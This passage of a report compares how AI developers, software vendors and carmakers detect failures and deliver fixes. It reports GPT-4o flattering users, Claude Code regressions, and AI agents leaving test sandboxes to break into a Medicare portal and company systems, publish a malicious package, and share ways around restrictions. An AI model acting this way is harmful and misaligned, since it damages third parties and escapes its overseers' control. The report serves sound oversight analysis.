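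Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of real users who had been given it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk of excessive agreeableness for some time, but none of the tests required before a release measured it. OpenAI gave the positive user results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

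The users' approval was part of the problem. If someone describes a reckless plan to quit their job and the model calls it brave, they may well click thumbs-up, and OpenAI's records would then count the failure as a success. One change in the update also trained the model on this kind of feedback, which OpenAI thinks may have made it more agreeable. The data an operator collects can therefore be misleading as well as useful, and a developer with less of this feedback might have paid more attention to its testers.

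OpenAI recognised the problem quickly once everyone had the new version:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: Staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm.
- Monday 28 April: They began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

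OpenAI took about three days to recognise that its GPT‑4o update was sycophantic and about five to withdraw it. This is some of the best evidence that developers discover failures faster when they run the service themselves, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate what staff saw in usage data from what users told them. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. With that many users, complaints would have arrived within days whoever ran the servers. In a single bank's app, the same model might have flattered customers for months before anyone objected.

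### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Anthropic was much slower to understand a decline in Claude Code in March and April 2026, even though this is the product where it can follow whole sessions. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful, repetitive and less capable. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

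| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use | Why Anthropic didn't catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude did less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Tests showed only slightly worse results and much shorter waits |
| A bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
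| Claude had to keep its answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | The tests Anthropic ran before release were too narrow |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, to stop Claude from thinking for so long that the program seemed to freeze. The company knew about the drawback but misjudged how much users would mind.

The second was an ordinary programming error. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted older reasoning again at every later step. Claude kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the error, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause.

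Employees might have caught these faults if they had used the same program as customers. Many were using versions meant for testing new features, and one of the experiments that hid the bug ran only inside the company. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

Anthropic called long-idle sessions a "corner case", but they were normal for the programmer Simon Willison (2026). He had 11 open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions. The developers in the factory study had also misjudged what was normal for their users, but Anthropic could have checked by counting idle sessions in its own records.

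The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Weeks of testing revealed no problem, but when Anthropic later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. An example with invented numbers shows why that is hard. Suppose users normally complain about 10% of sessions, and a fault affecting one session in five raises the rate in those sessions to 12%. The overall rate rises only to 10.4%, which could easily be chance. Comparing the affected sessions with the rest would make the difference clear, but Anthropic would first have to suspect what the affected sessions had in common.

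Anthropic thanks the users who sent reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples online, and says they "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix" the faults. This is striking because Anthropic ran the model, wrote the application and could link the requests. It later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes these weeks, so it had many records in which the decline might have been visible.

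Outsiders could also do part of the diagnosis because Claude Code leaves records on the user's computer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a user who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit without researching first and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm all her claims, but her findings fit the three causes well.

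Other outside measurements are harder to use. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. Veracode's result is almost no evidence about a decline in March, because it compares models and the main faults were in the application.

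Nolan also reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. If so, some of the delay came from Anthropic not believing its users. A company whose tests found no problem has a reason to doubt its customers, and more data can make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic's control of the service helped more once the company took the reports seriously. It could immediately rule out the API and the servers that run the model, and it could test each suspected change separately. If a licensee had written the application, Anthropic would have had to ask for every version of the program and its instructions. But customers who had built their own agents directly on the API never had the three faults, because Anthropic had introduced them in its own software.

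### Agents that left their developers' tests

Developers have the fullest access to agents they run in their own training and tests, because they set the task, keep the transcript and have no customer privacy to protect. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that such agents had broken into other organisations' computers weeks or months earlier.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released to Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

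OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The government made the breach public on 24 September, and Coker (2026) reported it that day in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and then at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia. Someone who relied only on the date of the public announcement would overestimate how long OpenAI took to discover the breach by at least six weeks.

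On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company started reviewing its own tests in response. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, the review began on 23 July, and by the end of that day Anthropic had found signs of trouble and stopped its cybersecurity tests.

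The review covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude reached the open internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, its partner in building the tests, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were connected to the internet. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded. Another scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application.

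| | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | Between 23 and 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |

Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI agent that carried out the search overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had used a password it found to take control of a third party's machine and had read someone's personal information.

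Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for a closer look. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Clio would have been the wrong tool because it looks for patterns across many conversations, and these incidents involved only a handful of runs.

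Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations in the first group didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. This is good evidence against the idea that outsiders find most failures that matter. If another company had run Claude and never searched its transcripts, those two intrusions might still be unknown.

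The transcripts also helped with diagnosis. According to CyberScoop, they showed that Opus 4.7 had recognised its targets were real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 had noticed signs that it was on the open internet but convinced itself otherwise, while the third model stopped once it decided the target was real. A victim's own logs would have contained the same kinds of commands in each case, but not the model's reasons for giving them.

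However, neither company's routine monitoring seems to have produced an alert in time. Both companies had the records from the first day but searched them properly only after the Hugging Face break-in. Microsoft and Ford likewise had data on failures that nobody had set up a monitor to find. In October 2026, an outside review by METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Outsiders have found some of this behaviour too. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a 4 September report by a group called the Nightingale Collective, which found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki. The agents had used the wiki to share answers and discuss how to get around restrictions. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. It may have already known about the posts, but the public learned about them from people who had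 found them on an open website.

### Failures that other people found by running the model

Companies choose whether to publish accounts like these, and their reasons differ. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after withdrawing it from hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic explained Claude Code's decline after weeks of public anger, so neither could easily have stayed silent. Anthropic's July disclosure was more voluntary, since two of the three victims did not know what had happened. Like the accident investigations, the published cases leave out most faults that developers fixed quickly and all those that nobody noticed.

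No comparable public record exists for licensed deployments. A bank that finds a fault in a licensed model will usually send the developer a private support request, and neither company gains much by publishing it. Licensees might report faults every day without outsiders knowing, so the lack of a public record doesn't show that they find few.

Some cases are public because the people running the model had their own reasons to report them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during its own cybersecurity tests. The institute is an unusual customer because its job is to look for such behaviour and publish what it finds. Anthropic said in September that it still planned to assess the test transcripts itself.

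Users of open-weight models can also inspect the model and the software that runs it. In March 2024, Daniel and Michael Han, who develop tools for adapting open models, reported eight bugs in public versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma. One bug rounded numbers too coarsely, which made the model's position information inexact in long texts. The failure was silent because the model still produced fluent answers. The Hans found the bugs by comparing different versions of the code, without needing any user's conversations.

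Open weights also create failures that the developer never sees on its own servers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI runs its model Kimi K2 as a service and publishes the weights, so other companies host it too. In 2025, users complained that the model was unreliable at calling other software. Moonshot sent the same requests to its own service and to several other hosts, and found that some of them made far more errors than its own. Moonshot could narrow down the cause because it had a working service of its own to compare with the others.

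## How fast corrections reach systems in use

After someone discovers a failure, the developer has to prepare a fix, which then has to reach every copy of the system in use. Both steps take time, and researchers who study security flaws measure the two delays separately. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), for example, calls the time spent fixing the source code "patch delay" and the time until users' machines have the fix "patch deployment".

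Developers that run their own deployments save time mainly on installing fixes. An operator's records can help engineers find the cause of a failure, but writing and testing the fix takes about as long whoever runs the system. Suppose a fix takes 20 days to write and test. A developer that runs the service can install it the next day. If 1,000 hospitals run their own copies and half of them take more than a month to install it, about 500 still have the fault on day 50.

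To correct systems in use quickly, a developer needs to be able to install updates, which it can do without operating the systems itself. Tesla, for example, sends software updates to cars that its customers own and drive.

### SharePoint, July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Organisations can run it on their own servers or use SharePoint Online, which Microsoft operates. In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint to break into hundreds of servers that customers ran. The flaws did not affect SharePoint Online, according to Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025).

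Pearson's *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it* (Reuters, 2025) reconstructs much of the timeline. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) adds the date of the earliest attempted attacks.

- May: A researcher demonstrated the original flaw at a hacking competition in Berlin and won $100,000.
- 7 July: Hackers may already have been trying to exploit it.
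- 8 July: Microsoft released a patch.
- About 18 July: Security firms noticed a wave of attacks. Hackers had found a way around the patch.
- 19 July: Microsoft published a warning.
- 21 July: Microsoft had new updates ready for every supported version.

The next day, Microsoft confirmed that its first fix had not worked. The complete fix came about two months after the demonstration, and running SharePoint Online evidently didn't help Microsoft get the first patch right.

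From 21 July, delivery of the fix depended on customers, who each had to install the update, replace the server's cryptographic keys and restart the web server software. They had to replace the keys because hackers had been stealing them, and a stolen key could let a hacker back into a patched server. Microsoft could have done all of this itself on a service it operated.

The security firm Eye Security checked 27,000 SharePoint servers between 18 and 23 July and found 396 compromised systems at at least 145 organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally*. Unpatched servers were harder to count. CIO Dive reported that a centre that shares security information among US state and local governments had detected more than 1,100 vulnerable servers. Censys (2025), a company that scans the internet, counted 9,665 exposed servers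 on 3 August but couldn't tell which had the patch.

About 47% of the servers Censys found were on Microsoft's network infrastructure. Many were probably machines that customers rented from Microsoft's cloud and managed themselves. If so, Microsoft had to wait for customers to install its fix, even though it owned the hardware.

Later flaws show how long it can take to patch the last servers. In April 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the number of internet addresses with a new SharePoint flaw had fallen from about 1,745 to 1,370 in a week. At that pace, fewer than 100 would have been left by mid-July, but ThaiCERT's *CISA Urges Administrators to Patch Actively Exploited SharePoint Server Vulnerabilities* reported more than 800 unpatched servers, though that count also covered a second flaw. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, warned on 14 July that hackers were exploiting both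 flaws.

The 2025 attacks on SharePoint are good evidence that fixes reach customers' own servers slowly. They are weaker evidence that hosted services get fixes sooner, because Microsoft didn't explain why SharePoint Online was safe. The online version may never have contained the flaws, in which case its users weren't protected by faster updates.

### Patching across thousands of organisations

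Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers many more products. It examines vulnerabilities that CISA lists as known to have been exploited by hackers, which organisations have most reason to fix quickly. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Qualys, a security company, gave Verizon more than a billion records of repairs to software flaws. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that 35% of the flawed installations in those records were still unfixed 28 days after CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed the flaw. About 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix. Organisations were fixing more flaws than ever, but they fell behind because the number of flawed installations had grown nearly eightfold in four years.

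Qualys sells tools for this work and benefits from the conclusion that manual patching is too slow. The 28 days also start from CISA's listing, which can come well after a patch is ready. In 2025, organisations had already patched about 12% of the installations before the listing, so these figures only roughly measure how quickly patches reach systems.

Fixes can also reach users slowly when one company controls most of the delivery process. Google maintains a shared version of Linux for Android phones and makes the Pixel phones that use it. *Aftershock* (2026) examined eight cases in which a known Linux flaw, exploitable on an Android device, was eventually fixed. The fix took more than 60 days to reach users in all eight cases and more than 180 days in four. Most of the delay came after the fix was in Google's shared version of Linux but before it reached Pixel phones. Eight cases are too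 few for a reliable average, but they show that a developer with its own update channel may still take months to deliver a fix.

### Recalls that need no garage

A US carmaker that finds a safety defect has to file a recall with NHTSA and repair the cars for free. If the defect is in software, the maker can often send the repair wirelessly, which still legally counts as a recall even though owners don't have to take their cars in.

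Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. The regulator, NHTSA, had concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla's remedy was meant to give them more effective warnings. Tesla reported its progress in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025 and 2026).

| Quarter | Cars with the remedy | Share of recalled cars |
|---|---|---|
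| April–June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| July–September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% |
| October–December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| October–December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

About 24,000 cars still lacked the remedy after two years, but this is fast delivery to cars the developer doesn't operate. Reaching the recall took much longer. The regulator had investigated Autopilot for more than two years before it took its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall two months later. Tesla could have sent new warnings at any time during those years, so the delay came from deciding whether there was a defect to correct.

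It then became unclear whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) closed the Autopilot investigation in April 2024 and announced a new one into the recall itself. NHTSA noted at the time that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Fortune (2024) reported that in a follow-up letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), investigators said they could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. The 98.8% is therefore the share of cars that received new software, and the share of drivers who became more attentive could be far lower.

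Another Tesla investigation has complaint counts from before and after updates. Some owners reported that their cars braked suddenly on the highway with nothing in front of them. NHTSA opened an inquiry into 695,000 cars on 16 February 2022, and Tesla released updates aimed at the problem that month and the next. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the inquiry in June 2026, complaints to the agency had grown from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 when the inquiry opened. There were 45 incident reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

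The updates may well have helped, but the complaint figures don't prove it. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints. If the later counts also refer to complaints to the agency, about 800 arrived between the opening of the inquiry and the end of 2023, mostly after Tesla had released both updates. NHTSA found that complaints rose around public events such as news stories and the opening of the inquiry. Owners who complained in 2023 may have been describing braking that had happened earlier, and owners who still had the problem in 2025 may have stopped complaining. The agency found no collisions and closed the case because the danger seemed low, but said it was not ruling out a defect.

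Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 robotaxis that Waymo itself operates and that sometimes drove into chains and gates. Waymo began releasing the corrected software on 7 November 2024 and had it in every car by 26 December, 49 days later. A correction a year later to how the cars behave around school buses took 12 days.

Waymo took at least six months to prepare the chain-and-gate fix. The earliest collision the regulator cited happened in December 2022. Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the regulator opened an inquiry in May 2024, but it does not say when that work began. It filed the recall in May 2025, more than four months after the last car got the new software, so the recall date is a poor measure of how fast Waymo acted.

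An operator can also limit harm before a fix is finished. In a 2026 recall over flooded roads, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps for every affected car by 20 April, while the permanent remedy was still in development. Waymo could do this because it decides where and when its cars drive. A company that licensed the same software to carmakers would have to persuade them or their customers to stay off the road in a storm, unless it had kept the right to impose limits remotely.

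### How a fix reaches an AI model's users

Some kinds of fix to an AI model reach only the developer's own users. The table shows three kinds of fix for a chatbot that gives wrong doses.

| Fix | Developer's own application | API customer on a fixed version | Hosting platform | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions, such as "check doses against the label" | At once | Only if the customer adds them | Only if the customer adds them | Only if the user adds them |
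| A new filter on the servers | At once | Usually at once | When the host installs it | Only if the user installs one |
| A new version of the model | When the developer switches | When the customer switches | When the host offers it and the customer switches | When the user downloads it |

Giving a model new instructions is the quickest fix. OpenAI did this the night before it began withdrawing the GPT-4o update from ChatGPT. But a company that uses the same model through the API writes its own instructions, so it wouldn't benefit from a change to ChatGPT's.

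API customers can often choose a dated version of a model. If a customer specifies "gpt-4o", OpenAI decides which version to run and can change it later. If the customer specifies "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", the model stays the same. A clinic that has tested a dated version on 500 past cases might keep using it to avoid repeating the tests every month. Customers on earlier dated versions never received the overly agreeable update, but they also don't receive improvements until they switch.

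Developers eventually force the switch by retiring old versions. As of late 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model, while Amazon Bedrock promised at least six months. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would remove the GPT-4.5 preview from its API. Microsoft let customers of the OpenAI models it hosted choose whether to be moved to the new default version automatically, be moved only when their old version expired, or stay on the old version until it stopped working.

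Because these schedules differ, a cloud platform can keep offering a version after its developer has retired it. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 3.5 and removed it from its API that October, but Bedrock kept it available into 2026. If Sonnet 3.5 misread a certain kind of prescription and its successor didn't, a hospital using Bedrock could have kept the fault for months longer than one using Anthropic's API. The hospital using Bedrock would also have had months longer to test the successor.

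A hosting platform doesn't always add much delay. In August 2025, a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. Anthropic reported the following month that the fault began on 5 August and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, and it had fully reached Anthropic's own service and Google's platform by 16 September and Amazon Bedrock by 18 September.

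Preparing the fix took about 30 days, and Bedrock's customers waited two days longer for it than Anthropic's did. The fault was in the software that directs requests to servers, so customers didn't have to test or choose anything. The fix also reached customers who had chosen a dated version, which keeps the model's parameters unchanged but not all the software around them.

A developer cannot set a retirement date for model weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2024, a research team at Microsoft published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the model, and copies soon reappeared online. Microsoft could not delete these copies or notify everyone who had them.

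One advantage of open weights is that users can correct some faults without waiting for the developer. A hospital with capable engineers, for example, could add its own dose checker the same afternoon it found a dosing error.

### When the update is the failure

A developer that can update every copy at once can also spread a new fault. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its software on customers' computers, and the update crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

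CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had installed it kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. A week later, CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the Windows computers running its software were back online.

CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of its main program, but not the kind of data file that caused the crash, so they had little chance to test it first. A hospital that uses an AI developer's own application is in a similar position, because its staff may be using a new model before anyone there has tried it on a real case. Releasing updates as dated versions is slower, but it gives hospitals time to find a bad update before it reaches their patients.

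The usual response is a staged release, in which a developer sends an update to a small group and expands the group only if no problems appear. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the devices that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, it promised to release such files in stages and to give customers more control over when they receive them.

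Staged release works best for faults that are frequent and obvious. If a new model gives a dangerous answer in one session out of 100,000, a trial of 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of producing at least one such answer, and somebody would still have to recognise it. OpenAI's small trial of its GPT-4o update did not catch the model's flattery of users.

A slow rollout also leaves the old fault in place for longer. Hackers got around Microsoft's first SharePoint patch in about ten days, so a security fix that takes three weeks to reach everyone may arrive too late for some. Developers have to weigh the harm from the known fault against the chance that the fix introduces a worse one, and a flaw that attackers are already exploiting usually justifies a faster release.

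A staged release could also help show whether the correction works, which Tesla's completion figures don't show. While only some users have the update, the developer can compare their failures with everyone else's during the same weeks, when both groups see the same news stories. If the developer randomly gave the update to half of 200,000 sessions and found 100 failures with the old version and 50 with the new one, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

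Waymo's 49-day release was too small for such a test. The company's recall report mentions 16 collisions with gates and chains over about two years, so one would expect only about one during the release even if the new software didn't work. An AI service with millions of sessions would have enough failures to compare, if the developer could recognise them.
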